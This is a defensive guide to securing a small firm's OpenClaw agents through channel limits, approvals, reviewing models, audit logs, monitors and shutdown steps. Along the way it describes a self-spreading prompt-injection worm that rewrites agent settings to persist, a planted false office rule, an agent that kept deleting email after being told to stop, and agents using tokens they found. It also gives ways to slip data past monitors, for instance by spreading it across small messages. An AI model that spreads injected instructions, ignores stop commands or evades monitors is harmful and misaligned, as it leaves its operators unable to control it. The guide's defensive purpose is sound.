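A turn limit ends one exchange but doesn't stop an agent from starting another. If the mail agent wrote to the coordinator at each of its 48 daily checks and each message led to five further turns, the firm would pay for 240 extra turns a day. A request limit is even weaker protection, because a loop could still make 43,200 requests a day at OpenClaw's A2A limit of 30 a minute. The simplest safeguard is to let agents answer messages but not start conversations.

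Errors spread in a similar way. If the web-research agent mistakes the price of a pallet of slate for the price per square metre, the coordinator repeats it and a surveyor may copy it into a quote. Asking the coordinator to confirm the figure doesn't help, because it has only the other agent's message. Two agents that give the same price may have taken it from the same source. The web-research agent should therefore include the page address with each price, so that the surveyor can check it without matching up two agents' logs.

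An attacker can write a message that spreads by itself from one agent to the next. *ClawWorm* (2026) tested this on OpenClaw agents in a closed test network, in 1,800 trials with four language models, three ways of delivering the message and three kinds of harmful instruction. A successful message changed the agent's saved configuration so that the attack survived a restart, and the agent then passed the message on. The attack succeeded in 64.5% of the trials, with large differences between models.

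That rate comes from messages designed to spread among agents that could change their own settings and write to others. At the surveying firm, a read-only instruction file would make it harder for the message to persist, and an agent with no sending tool couldn't start a conversation to pass it on. The agent could still put hostile text in a reply, so the coordinator would remain exposed.

Agents can also communicate even when their operator intended to keep them separate. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

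### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network that opened in late January 2026, was the largest public experiment in agents writing to one another. Agents, many of them running on OpenClaw, were supposed to write all the posts while people watched. To join, an agent read instructions from the site, including one to return every few hours for new instructions. Willison warned at the time that anyone who took over the site could instruct all of those agents at once.

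The security company Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* (2026) that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database. It contained 1.5 million access tokens for agents' accounts, about 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. An outsider could have posted as any agent, or edited a post that thousands of agents would later read. Moltbook closed the gap within hours of Wiz's report.

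The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The site didn't check whether a post came from an AI or from a person using a script.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. An agent on a heartbeat posts at fairly regular intervals, and human prompting disrupts this pattern. Li examined six widely shared episodes, including agents that appeared to found a religion or declare hostility towards humans, and found that none clearly started with an agent acting alone. Three came from accounts with the irregular timing typical of human prompting, one was mixed, and two had too few posts to judge. Timing is indirect evidence, since an outage or a job started by an outside event also makes posts irregular. But Li's results and the ownership figures suggest that Moltbook is poor evidence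 of what agents do by themselves.

For an operator, the more practical problem is that Moltbook's agents read text from unknown people and treated it as conversation with other agents. An office agent has no reason to join such a network.

### The firm's permitted channels

If every agent can write to every other, n agents have n × (n − 1) one-way channels, so ten agents have 90. If one of the ten is a coordinator and all messages go through it, there are only 18, one in each direction between the coordinator and each of the other nine. Adding an eleventh agent creates 20 new channels in the first design and two in the second.

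Fewer channels also make it harder for hostile text to spread. Suppose each agent that receives a hostile instruction has an independent 20% chance of passing it to any given agent it can message. In the open design, an instruction that reaches the mail agent has at least a 20% chance of reaching the web-research agent. If it has to go through the coordinator, the chance is 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But a manipulated coordinator can reach every other agent, and if the coordinator fails, so does the briefing. The coordinator should therefore have the fewest tools and read the least outside text.

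With three agents, the firm has six possible channels and needs four:

```
      Staff (office chat)
              ↕
         Coordinator
          ↕       ↕
  Mail agent     Web-research agent
      ↑                  ↑
 Shared inbox      Listed websites
```

| From | To | What may pass |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Mail agent | A request for messages that affect the day's surveys |
| Mail agent | Coordinator | Client, survey, requested change and time of the email |
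| Coordinator | Web-research agent | Town names and a list of materials, but no client names or street addresses |
| Web-research agent | Coordinator | Weather, prices and the address of each page |

OpenClaw has a setting, `tools.agentToAgent.allow`, that lists which agents may take part in messages between agents. It doesn't set a direction. If the office manager lists all three agents, the list also permits the mail agent to write to the web-research agent. She has to use the tool lists to close that channel:

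1. Leave session visibility at `all`, because the narrower settings would stop the coordinator from reaching the other agents.
2. List the three agents in `tools.agentToAgent.allow`, so that an agent added later can't join in automatically.
3. Give the coordinator `sessions_send` and deny it the tools that list, read and search sessions.
4. Deny all the session tools to the mail and web-research agents. The Gateway returns their answers to the coordinator, so they don't need a sending tool.
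5. Keep the coordinator outside the sandbox, since a sandboxed agent can by default reach only sessions it has started.

With these settings, the mail agent can't alert the coordinator if a client cancels at 10:00, so the staff may not notice until someone looks at the inbox. A second scheduled job at noon would shorten the wait without opening another channel.

The office manager should also check the allowlist whenever she removes an agent. OpenClaw deletes the agent's name from the list, and if that leaves the list empty, all agents can reach each other again. The command `openclaw security audit` identifies agents with unrestricted access. After each update, she can ask the web-research agent to send the mail agent a harmless test message. If the message arrives, one of the settings has stopped working.

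## Deciding which actions need approval

The tool lists either give an agent a power or take it away, but some actions need a middle option. For example, the surveying firm wants the mail agent to help with replies to clients, but nobody can recall a wrong reply. Requiring approval means that the agent pauses until a person or a separate model permits the action. This lets the office manager keep the agent's help without giving up control, but each approval takes somebody's attention.

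### Asking for a pause and enforcing one

An operator can write "ask me before you send anything" in an agent's instructions, or she can set the framework to hold every sending request until someone answers. The model may ignore the written rule, but the framework will still hold the request. Summer Yue relied on a written rule when she told her agent to "confirm before acting", according to Feig in *Your OpenClaw agents can empty your inbox and leak your data*.

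*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested both methods on three coding agents running without their usual permission prompts. The written method was a 278-word rules file in the project folder. The enforced method was a gate that blocked forbidden requests to a simulated service, using a filter with no model in it. The tests tempted the agents to break the rules, for example by placing a powerful access token next to an expired one. With the gate in place, the agents tried something forbidden in 5 of 90 steps (3 without the rules file and 2 with it), and the gate blocked every forbidden request. In runs with no gate and only a neutral file, the same kinds of request reached the service 7 times in 45.

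These numbers are too small to show whether the rules file reduced the attempts. Because of a scripting error, there were also no runs against the simulated service with the rules file but without the gate. The file may still have helped. In all five runs without it, one agent used a token it had found. With the file, that agent tried to do so in only one of five runs, and the gate blocked it.

The file also did some harm. OpenAI's Codex CLI's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7% because it obeyed a rule in the file that conflicted with the tasks. An operator should therefore keep written rules few and clear, and use code to block any action that must never happen.

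### What an approver needs to see

Suppose the office manager gave the mail agent a sending tool and required the surveyor's approval for each use. The agent still has the false office rule in its notes, and a client has asked for another copy of his report. If the approval card says only "Mail agent wants to send an email", the surveyor will probably press yes. The surveyor needs five pieces of information to decide whether to approve the email.

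| The card should show | In this case | What the surveyor can check |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action | Send this text with one attachment | Whether the text promises anything |
| The target | The client, with a copy to a second address | Whether he recognises both |
| The data that would leave | The client's survey report | Whether both recipients should have it |
| The reason | The client asked for another copy at 14:00 | Whether the client did ask |
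| The origin of each instruction | The client's email; for the second address, a note from the 8:00 run | Whether anyone at the firm made that rule |

The framework's code should fill in the action, the target and the data from the tool request. The model writes the reason, and a manipulated model can write a convincing one. The origin is the hardest to show because the marks that record it must survive as content moves from the email to the note to the draft.

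The agent's action must also match what the person approved. If the agent can change the recipient after the surveyor presses yes, his check is useless. Paperclip is an open-source framework that organises agents like a company, with a person as its board. According to Paperclip's *Human control at agent speed*, an approval covers one version of a plan, and changing the plan cancels the approval. For single actions, Paperclip shows the exact change, disables the buttons if the target has changed since the request, and lets unanswered requests expire.

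### What OpenClaw's command approvals cover

OpenClaw's best-documented approvals are for commands on the host. The 25 November 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists five modes.

| Mode | What happens when an agent wants to run a command |
|---|---|
| `deny` | OpenClaw blocks it |
| `allowlist` | It runs only if it is on the list |
| `ask` | It runs if it is on the list; otherwise a person decides |
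| `auto` | It runs if it is on the list; otherwise a second model allows it once, denies it or asks a person |
| `full` (the default on the host) | It runs without an ordinary prompt |

When a person approves a command for a paired computer, the approval covers the exact arguments, the folder the command runs in and, where applicable, the program's location. On the Gateway's own computer, OpenClaw identifies each program in the command before the review and checks it again before launch. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to tie the approval to the script file. It refuses to run the script if the file changes after the approval or if OpenClaw can't tell which file to check.

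An approved script may load other files that OpenClaw hasn't checked, and an approved command can change any file its account can change. Approvals, like named operator roles, are guardrails and don't isolate users from one another, so OpenClaw recommends sandboxes and separate machines where the operator needs a strong boundary.

The "always allow" button can grant much more for a connected tool than for a command. For a command, it lets the agent run the same command again with the same arguments in the same folder. But when OpenClaw runs Codex, the button can give an agent lasting permission to use one tool on a connected server "with any arguments". If somebody pressed it for an email tool, the agent could then email anyone.

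An agent that controls the screen might click the approval button itself. On a Mac, OpenClaw hides its approval panels from one screenshot tool and blocks the agent's clicks and typing while a request is waiting, but these guards don't cover browser automation. This is another reason to keep the web-research agent's browser away from the Gateway's control page.

If nobody answers a command request, OpenClaw denies it by default. This default is right for unattended work, though it may cause a job to fail. The firm's three agents have no shell, so the office manager can set the mode to `deny` for all of them.

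### How many requests a person can answer

Approvals can take up a large part of a working day. If each of the office's original 144 daily runs needs three approvals, a person must answer 432 requests, which takes 2.4 hours a day at 20 seconds each. The 87 runs outside office hours would leave 261 requests waiting at 8:30, and answering them would take 87 minutes before any other work could start. With only the mail agent's 48 daily checks, approvals would still take 48 minutes a day, which is a lot for decisions about sorting mail.

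People also stop reading the requests. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. For better evidence, Anthropic ran a controlled experiment. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company, gave them coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

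The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than the office manager would be with her clients' mail. Anthropic also ran the experiment to support a product that replaces the prompts. But neither fact easily explains the decline within a session, because both applied equally to early and late prompts.

Users also find ways to get fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules permit a whole programming language, such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. If the office manager asks her colleagues for too many approvals, they may also look for a way to stop the requests.

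People are more likely to reject a whole plan than a single action. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, against 3% of individual requests. Plans may be worse than commands, or easier to have an opinion about, but a person can judge a whole plan without working out what each step is for. A surveyor can probably judge a finished email to a client he knows better than separate requests to open a thread, attach a file and add a recipient.

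### Having a second model review the requests

Some companies now give most of these decisions to another model. OpenAI's own staff use Codex in a sandbox that limits where it can write and whether it can reach the network (OpenAI, 2026). When an action would go beyond those limits, Codex sends the planned action and recent context to a separate agent called Auto-review. This agent can approve a low-risk action, or a riskier one that the user has sufficiently authorised. Other requests wait for a person to review them.

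Auto-review works alongside fixed rules and a network policy. The rules let common harmless commands through and can block dangerous ones, regardless of any model's assessment. The network policy permits known destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators set the requirements, and staff can't override them. OpenAI's account gives no error rates for the reviewer.

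Anthropic has published more about the equivalent feature in Claude Code, called auto mode. From version 2.1.283, it is the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how a request passes through it:

1. Tools that can only read, and actions that match a narrow rule the user has written, run without review.
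2. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect and undo them.
3. Everything else goes to a fast filter, which answers yes or no and blocks when in doubt.
4. If the filter blocks the action, the reviewing model considers it again, this time reasoning step by step.
5. If the reviewer still blocks it, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way.

After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person, or ends the run if nobody is there.

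The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool requests, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. A manipulated agent therefore can't argue for its request, and text from a hostile web page can't reach the reviewer directly.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

Published error rates depend heavily on who chose the test cases. Anthropic ran several of these tests itself and worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on another. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports on a separate stress test that used deliberately unclear requests.

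| Test of Claude Code's auto mode | Who decided what was dangerous | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff | Anthropic | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Staff who refused the action, or a later review | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | Anthropic, which generated them | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands from the experiment with 1,053 testers | The experiment's designers | Missed 11% |
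| Attacks planted in real coding sessions | Apollo Research | Missed 12% before Anthropic's changes and 7% after |
| 128 ambiguous requests about running computer systems | The stress test's designers | Missed 81% |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday mistakes because it comes from actions an agent actually attempted. But it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, so its cases may be easier than those in real use. In the stress test, many risky changes never reached the reviewer because they were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review.

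Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model classified the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences between the users or their work could explain part of the gap.

Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested both companies' products on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, trying each ten times. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models with no reviewer, so most of the difference comes from the models doing the tasks. Auto-review still seems useful, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. OpenAI released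 a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

### When to rely on a model's review

The best argument for using a second model to review requests is that, in the experiment, its detection rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. If one in 1,000 of the office's 432 daily requests is dangerous, there will be about 13 dangerous requests in 30 days. A model that misses 17% of them would let about two through, while a person who catches 5% would let through about 12. The model would also wrongly block one or two harmless requests a day. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude has worked nine times longer between interruptions since the company introduced auto mode. A person can spend the time saved on the few decisions that matter.

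Anthropic acknowledges that its classifier may be worse than manual approval for someone who reads every request carefully, and advises against replacing that review with the classifier where mistakes would do serious harm.

A reviewing model can also miss the same problems as the agent it checks, especially if both come from the same company. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer prevents them from swaying its decision, but it doesn't help if both models misinterpret a command in the same way.

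Missing context causes errors too. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* adds that the reviewer may not know enough about the user's systems to recognise a risk.

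This could be worse for an always-on agent. A reviewer judges an action against what the user asked for, but during a heartbeat the only request may be an instruction stored weeks ago. OpenClaw also delivers messages from other agents in the user's role, so a reviewer that ignored the mark attached to them could mistake a stranger's copied "office rule" for the office manager's consent. Anthropic had a similar problem because sub-agents receive their parent's instructions as if a user had written them. Claude Code therefore reviews a task before the parent hands it over, while the reviewer can still see that the parent chose it.

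A second model is most useful for reviewing frequent actions that can do only limited harm and whose risks are visible in the request itself. It is a poor final check on an email to a client, because it may not have information about what the firm has promised that client.

### Paperclip's defaults

Good approval screens don't help if the software never shows them. A September 2026 test of Paperclip's default settings found that permission prompts were off, agents could recruit other agents, and spending exceeded a cap.

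The approval prompts come from the coding agents that Paperclip starts, such as Claude Code and Codex, and each agent has an option to turn them off. It is unclear whether Paperclip has changed its default for this option, so an operator should check the setting for every agent.

Paperclip (2026) deliberately turned off approval for new agents by default in newly created companies, announcing the change in its release notes of 28 April. Operators could turn it on, and existing companies kept their settings. In June, Paperclip's *Approvals* still stated that an agent couldn't create another by itself and had to submit a request showing the new agent's role, model, settings and monthly budget. The July copy of the homepage, Paperclip's *A team of agents*, also promised that agents couldn't hire without the owner's approval. An operator who believed either page and kept the default in a new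 company would never have been asked to approve a new agent.

The spending cap failed because Paperclip could only count costs reported to it. One user reported that a Codex agent on a subscription used 19.8 million input tokens in an hour while Paperclip recorded no spending. Paperclip has since added a budget check before each run, but that check can't help if the recorded cost is zero. The 3 December copy of Paperclip's *Set a budget for every agent. Get a receipt for every run* confirms that subscription runs still count as $0.

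Even when Paperclip records a run's cost, it does so only after the run finishes. In its documented example, an agent with a $50 cap has spent $47 when a $6 run ends, so the total reaches $53 before Paperclip pauses the agent. If five such runs finished together, the total could reach $77. Only a person can raise the cap afterwards. Because an agent can exceed its cap before Paperclip pauses it, an operator also needs to set a limit with the model provider.

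### The surveying firm's approvals

The office manager can now sort the firm's actions into four groups. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can't override* recommends extra authorisation or human approval for payments, changes to permissions and transfers of sensitive data, none of which her agents can make alone.

| Group | Actions | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Read and sort the inbox, save drafts, write daily notes, read the calendar, open listed websites, post the briefing | Tool lists and the network filter |
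| Reviewed by a model | The coordinator's questions to the web-research agent, and that agent's searches | A plugin that blocks text containing client details |
| Approved by a person | Reply to a client, move a survey, use a price in a quote, order materials, add a website to the list, save a client's preference in long-term memory | The agents lack the means, so a person takes the last step |
| Forbidden | Delete mail, open the archive of client reports, run commands, sign in to websites, create jobs or agents, change instructions or permissions | Tool lists and the read-only instruction file |

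The firm can have a person approve actions without using an approval card. The mail agent saves a draft, and a surveyor reads it and sends it from his own account. This takes a little longer than pressing a button, but the agent can't change the email after he has read it, and nobody can press "always allow". It also works at night, because the draft waits in the folder until morning.

For the model-reviewed group, she would have to add a plugin that checks messages and searches, because OpenClaw's `auto` mode reviews commands and the firm's agents don't run any. Ordinary code can check for the names and street addresses in the client list, and a model could catch less obvious descriptions, such as "the vicar's house by the bridge". Until she has the plugin, the rule that the coordinator sends only town names and materials is an instruction that the model might not follow.

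If the staff review 20 replies and make five other decisions a day, at a minute each, they spend 25 minutes a day on approvals. The surveyor responsible for each job should read its drafts, since he knows what the client has been promised. This also divides the work, so nobody gets close to 50 requests in one sitting.

After a few weeks, someone will probably suggest letting the mail agent send routine replies itself. Suppose the surveyors have sent 100 drafts in a row without finding a mistake. Even if they read every draft properly, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, or three wrong emails in a working week at 20 replies a day. If they have started sending drafts without reading them, the 100 approvals are no evidence that the agent is accurate.

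## Recording, monitoring and stopping the agents

A surveyor who reads every draft from the mail agent sees only the end of its work, not which notes it used or what it told the coordinator. The office manager needs records of the rest, alerts when she should check them, and a way to stop everything if she finds something wrong.

### What a record has to answer

Suppose a client complains that a stranger knew the date of his survey. The office manager would ask five questions to find out whether the agents leaked the date.

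| Question | What the record needs | Where she can look |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what started the run? | The person, job or other agent | Identity records, job history |
| On whose authority did it act? | The permission or approval that applied | Identity records, approval records |
| What had the model read? | The notes, files and messages in its context | Transcript, daily copies of the notes |
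| Which tool did it use, and how? | The tool's name, the exact request and the result | Transcript |
| What changed? | The effect on the mailbox, calendar or website | The outside service's own log |

OpenClaw keeps an audit ledger of agent activity, separate from the transcripts. By default, the ledger records when each run and tool action started and ended and whether it succeeded, according to the 24 November 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Audit records*. It never stores message text, tool requests or results, so it can show that the web-research agent used its browser successfully at 7:02, but not which page the agent opened.

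OpenClaw doesn't keep message or identity records by default. Identity records show who started a run, which permissions applied and which agent delegated the work. The office manager should turn both on now, because OpenClaw doesn't add records for activity that happened before they were turned on.

Identity records don't always name the person who started a run. A shared password or a paired phone doesn't identify anyone, and if the Gateway combines messages from two surveyors into one turn, it lists the person who started that turn as unknown. When a record does include a name, it is evidence only of who started the run. OpenClaw doesn't treat it as proof that the person's rights were checked.

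The ledger keeps entries for 30 days and, according to the 26 August copy of OpenClaw's *Audit history*, holds at most 100,000 rows. Each tool action takes two rows, one for its start and one for its end, so a company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would fill the ledger in five days. If the surveying firm's agents take 500 actions in 50 runs a day, they add 1,100 rows daily, two for each action and two for each run. That comes to 33,000 rows in 30 days, well under the limit.

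OpenClaw never delays an agent to save an audit entry, so a crash or an overloaded queue can lose entries. The August page warns that "absence of a row proves nothing." Hermes Agent is stricter about recurring jobs, since according to Nous Research it either carries out each scheduled run or logs the reason for skipping it.

The agent's own records are weak evidence for answering the last question in the table, because a tool can report success when nothing has changed. Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done* explains that Claude Tag, the company's agent for organisations, acts under its own service accounts, so its actions appear separately in each connected tool's log. The mail agent's separate account provides the same benefit if the firm's mail service keeps such a log.

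### What investigators recovered from a disk

Gruber and Hilgert (2026) tested how much of an agent's activity an investigator could reconstruct. They installed OpenClaw 2026.2.2-3 on a Linux virtual machine and carried out a series of known actions. After each one, they saved an image of the disk and compared it with the previous image. They then checked what they had recovered against what they had done.

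| Question | What they could recover | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| What did the user ask? | The full text and time, and for Telegram the sender's identity | |
| What did the agent do? | Each tool request with its result and any error | Changes that people made to files without the agent |
| Did a timer start it? | The job's definition and the outcome of each run | |
| Did another agent start it? | The parent's request and often the sub-agent's transcript | Some entries in the sub-agent list, which OpenClaw could remove after an hour |
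| Why did the agent do it? | The reasoning text or summary that the model's provider returned | The full reasoning, where the provider returned only a summary |
| What had the model read? | Notes, files and the points at which compaction happened | The exact context |

The missing context matters most for the false office rule. An investigator could find the rule in the mail agent's notes and an outside address in its draft, but could not always prove that the rule was in the model's context when it wrote the draft. The daily copies of the notes that the office manager already keeps would help by showing roughly when the rule appeared. The reasoning text might help too, but a model's account of its reasoning often leaves out what influenced it.

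In a sub-agent's transcript, the parent agent's instruction has the role "user", so it looks like something a person typed. An investigator has to trace it to the parent's request to start the sub-agent. This version of OpenClaw renamed deleted transcripts instead of erasing them, but runtime logs disappeared after 24 hours.

Repeating an action doesn't reliably show what happened the first time. When the researchers asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited its heartbeat file. An investigator who checked only the job list could miss the reminder.

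The study covered one early version on one operating system and left out network traffic and the computer's working memory. OpenClaw has since moved current transcripts into a database for each agent, according to its *Secrets, storage, and logs*. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* still directs operators to the old session files, where they may now find only archives. Other frameworks may keep fewer records. Gruber and Hilgert cite an earlier examination of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for groups of agents, in which investigators recovered no structured record of tool use.

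### Keeping a copy out of the agents' reach

OpenClaw stores its transcripts on the same disk as the agents' other files, and any program with access to the transcript folder can read them. An agent with a shell under the Gateway's account can probably change them too. Gruber and Hilgert suggest comparing the runtime log with the transcript, since a tool request that appears only in the log may be a sign of tampering. But an agent that can edit the transcript can probably also edit the log.

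The office manager therefore needs a copy of the records on another computer, under an account that can add records but can't change or delete them. The Gateway computer should send each record as soon as it's written, because if the copy were made only at midnight, an agent manipulated at 8:00 would have until then to alter the original. For a complete archive, OpenClaw recommends an outside system that receives records through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting logs and measurements.

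The firm's three agents have no shell, so the copy mainly protects against a software flaw or a mistake in the tool lists. The copy is also a second store of client mail, because transcripts contain whatever the tools returned. The office manager should encrypt the copy, limit access to herself and one colleague, and set a date for deleting old records.

### Checking one action, a sequence and several agents

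Nobody will read 500 tool requests a day, so software has to choose what the office manager looks at.

| Check | Example of what it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One action | A web search that contains a client's street address | Harm spread over several harmless-looking actions |
| A sequence in one agent | An agent reads private mail, then opens an unfamiliar website | Steps too far apart, or divided among agents |
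| Several agents | A client's name passes from the mail agent through the coordinator into a web search | Reworded information, and routes that leave no record |

A filter on single actions might flag any message with more than five client addresses, but an agent could send 40 addresses in eight messages of five without triggering it. A check on the daily total would catch this if the agent sent all eight messages in one day, but not if it sent one a day.

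The order of actions also matters. Opening an unfamiliar website is normal for a research agent, but more suspicious just after an agent has read private mail. A program can look for such pairs, or a model can read the whole series of actions and judge what they are leading to. When OpenAI restored access to a long-running model in 2026, it monitored the model's sequences of actions. These checks fail if they cover too short a period. A check limited to a single session won't connect an email from Monday with a draft on Thursday that uses a note based on that email.

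At the surveying firm, no single agent both reads private mail and searches the web, so only a check across agents would reveal client data moving from the agent that reads mail to the one that searches. OpenClaw's identity records link a sub-agent to its parent, but the firm's agents exchange session messages instead, so the office manager may have to match times and session names herself. The check also misses activity outside the recorded channels, such as the unsanctioned board used by the supposedly isolated agents in METR's report. A monitor that reads every agent's transcripts holds more private data than any one agent, so it needs at least as much protection.

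### ClawKeeper's separate watcher

*ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a security system for OpenClaw with three layers. The first is a set of written safety rules in the agent's context. The second is a plugin that scans for risky settings, logs activity and detects changes to important files. The third is the watcher, a separate OpenClaw agent that does none of the user's work.

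Plugins in the working agent send the watcher its messages, context and tool requests as they happen. If the watcher judges that the work is becoming unsafe, it signals the working agent to pause and ask the user. The watcher is a separate program, so it remains in place even if an instruction makes the working agent remove its own safety plugins.

With all three layers running together, ClawKeeper stopped 123 of 140 test attacks. The test used 20 attacks of each of seven kinds, including prompt injection, credential leaks and malicious skills, and two people judged each result. ClawKeeper stopped 85% to 90% of each kind. Seven other security tools each covered at most three kinds, and stopped 45% to 70% of the attacks of those kinds. In a separate test, the watcher's success rate rose from about 90% to 95% as it processed 100 cases and updated its own knowledge.

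These results are promising but imprecise. With 20 attacks of each kind, a score of 90% is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 99%. ClawKeeper's developers also built the benchmark. All 140 cases were attacks, so the test didn't measure how often ClawKeeper would interrupt harmless work.

The watcher has weaknesses too. Hostile text can reach it because it receives the session's messages, whereas the reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode isn't given tool results. It also depends on plugins inside the agent it watches, so an operator should treat a sudden lack of reports as an alarm. An agent with shell access might be able to stop the watcher if both run under the same account on one computer. If the user is asleep, pausing the run to wait for an answer is of limited use, and it would be better to end it.

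Running the watcher on the same machine takes about as much computing power as a second OpenClaw. Hosting it on another server means sending the session data there. The surveying firm's agents can't send mail or run commands, so the office manager can start with a few exact rules and reconsider a watcher before she lets the agents do either.

### How many alerts are real

An accurate monitor can still produce mostly false alarms, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and the monitor detects 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

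- Real problems flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9
- Total: about 109 alerts a day

Only 9 or 10 of the 109 alerts are real. Reading all 109 at three minutes each takes about five and a half hours. The monitor also misses one harmful action every two days.

| Change | Alerts to read each day | Real problems among them | Harmful actions missed each day |
|---|---|---|---|
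| None | 109 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| False alarms fall from 1% to 0.1% | 19.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Staff read the 20 highest-ranked alerts, which include 8 real ones | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Narrower permissions leave 1,000 actions that could do harm, of which 1 does | 11 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Better ranking saves about four and a half hours of reading a day, but the staff overlook one or two real problems that the monitor flagged. Narrower permissions cut both the reading and the missed harm to a tenth, because most harmful actions can no longer happen, although the share of alerts that are real stays at about one in eleven. The company should therefore narrow permissions before it spends money on a better monitor.

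Harm is probably much rarer at the surveying firm. If its agents take 15,000 actions a month and one is harmful, the same monitor would produce about 150 false alarms for a single real problem. After a few weeks, the office manager would probably stop reading them. Exact rules in ordinary code suit her better. She can set an alert for each of these events:

- A draft contains an email address that isn't in the client or supplier list.
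- The browser tries to reach a host that isn't on its list.
- An agent requests a tool that its permissions deny.
- Somebody or something changes a job, an instruction file or a permission.
- The other computer receives no new records for an hour.

Nobody will see an alert between 18:00 and 8:30, so a small program outside the Gateway can stop the Gateway automatically when any of the first four events occurs. At worst, a false alarm would then result in a missing briefing. She shouldn't connect the general monitor to that program, because the monitor would trigger a shutdown of the agents about five times a day.

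### Why closing the chat may stop nothing

The chat window is only a connection to the Gateway, so closing it doesn't end a run. Stronger measures also leave some work going.

| What the operator does | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the chat | Nothing | Everything |
| Sends `/stop` in the chat | That conversation's work, its queue and its active sub-agents | Scheduled jobs, other agents' sessions and separate background commands |
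| Restarts the Gateway | Current runs, briefly | The interrupted runs, waiting messages and jobs, after the restart |
| Kills the Gateway process | Current runs, until the operating system restarts the Gateway | Much the same |
| Stops the Gateway service and leaves it off | Its jobs, incoming messages and runs | Orders already placed elsewhere, and anyone using a stolen key |

Whether a message stops an OpenClaw agent depends on its wording. *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists short phrases that end a run when sent alone, including "stop" and "abort". The list includes all three phrases that Summer Yue sent while her agent kept deleting email. By default, OpenClaw passes a longer message, such as "please leave the roofing emails alone", to the model during the run, and the model may not obey it.

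According to the 25 October copy of OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, a sub-agent that has started keeps running when its parent finishes normally or times out. `/stop` cancels sub-agents and reports how many it stopped and how many it couldn't. The operator has to read that reply, because any sub-agent that `/stop` couldn't cancel is still running.

Restarting OpenClaw may not stop what its agents were doing. Before an orderly shutdown, OpenClaw records which sessions are working. At the next start, it prompts each interrupted agent to check the current state and continue, as the 26 November copy of OpenClaw's *Restart recovery* explains. It can do the same after a crash. Resuming the work is useful after a power cut, but after an attack it can restart the harmful activity.

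An operator can prevent this by changing `OPENCLAW_GATEWAY_RESTART_RESUME_SCOPE` before the next start. OpenClaw then doesn't resume the stopped work or process queued messages. Scheduled jobs and outgoing messages follow separate rules, so the operator has to deal with them herself.

### The order for stopping and recovering

If data is leaving the computer, the operator should first disconnect it from the network. Otherwise, these steps keep new work from starting while she deals with tasks already running.

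1. **Halt the scheduler and incoming triggers.** Save the list of jobs, then disable them all. Turn off the mailbox watcher and direct messages from the chat services, but keep the Gateway's control page open for the next step.
2. **End runs and sub-agents.** Send `/stop` in every active session and read the replies. Then stop the Gateway service and look for leftover commands in the operating system's list of processes. Stopping runs explicitly comes before the shutdown because, in OpenClaw's October documentation, a sub-agent interrupted by a restart could resume but an explicitly stopped one couldn't.
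3. **Withdraw credentials.** From another computer, suspend the agents' accounts and cancel their keys at each service. An attacker who copied a key doesn't need the Gateway to use it.
4. **Preserve records.** Copy OpenClaw's whole folder, its logs and the network filter's log. Write down the software version and the time.
5. **Inspect memory and jobs.** Look for false notes, unfamiliar jobs, changed instructions, new plugins and wider permissions. Configuration backups can show what changed and roughly when.
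6. **Undo effects.** Use the transcripts and the outside services' logs to list everything the agents did. Reverse what can be reversed and tell the people affected by the rest.
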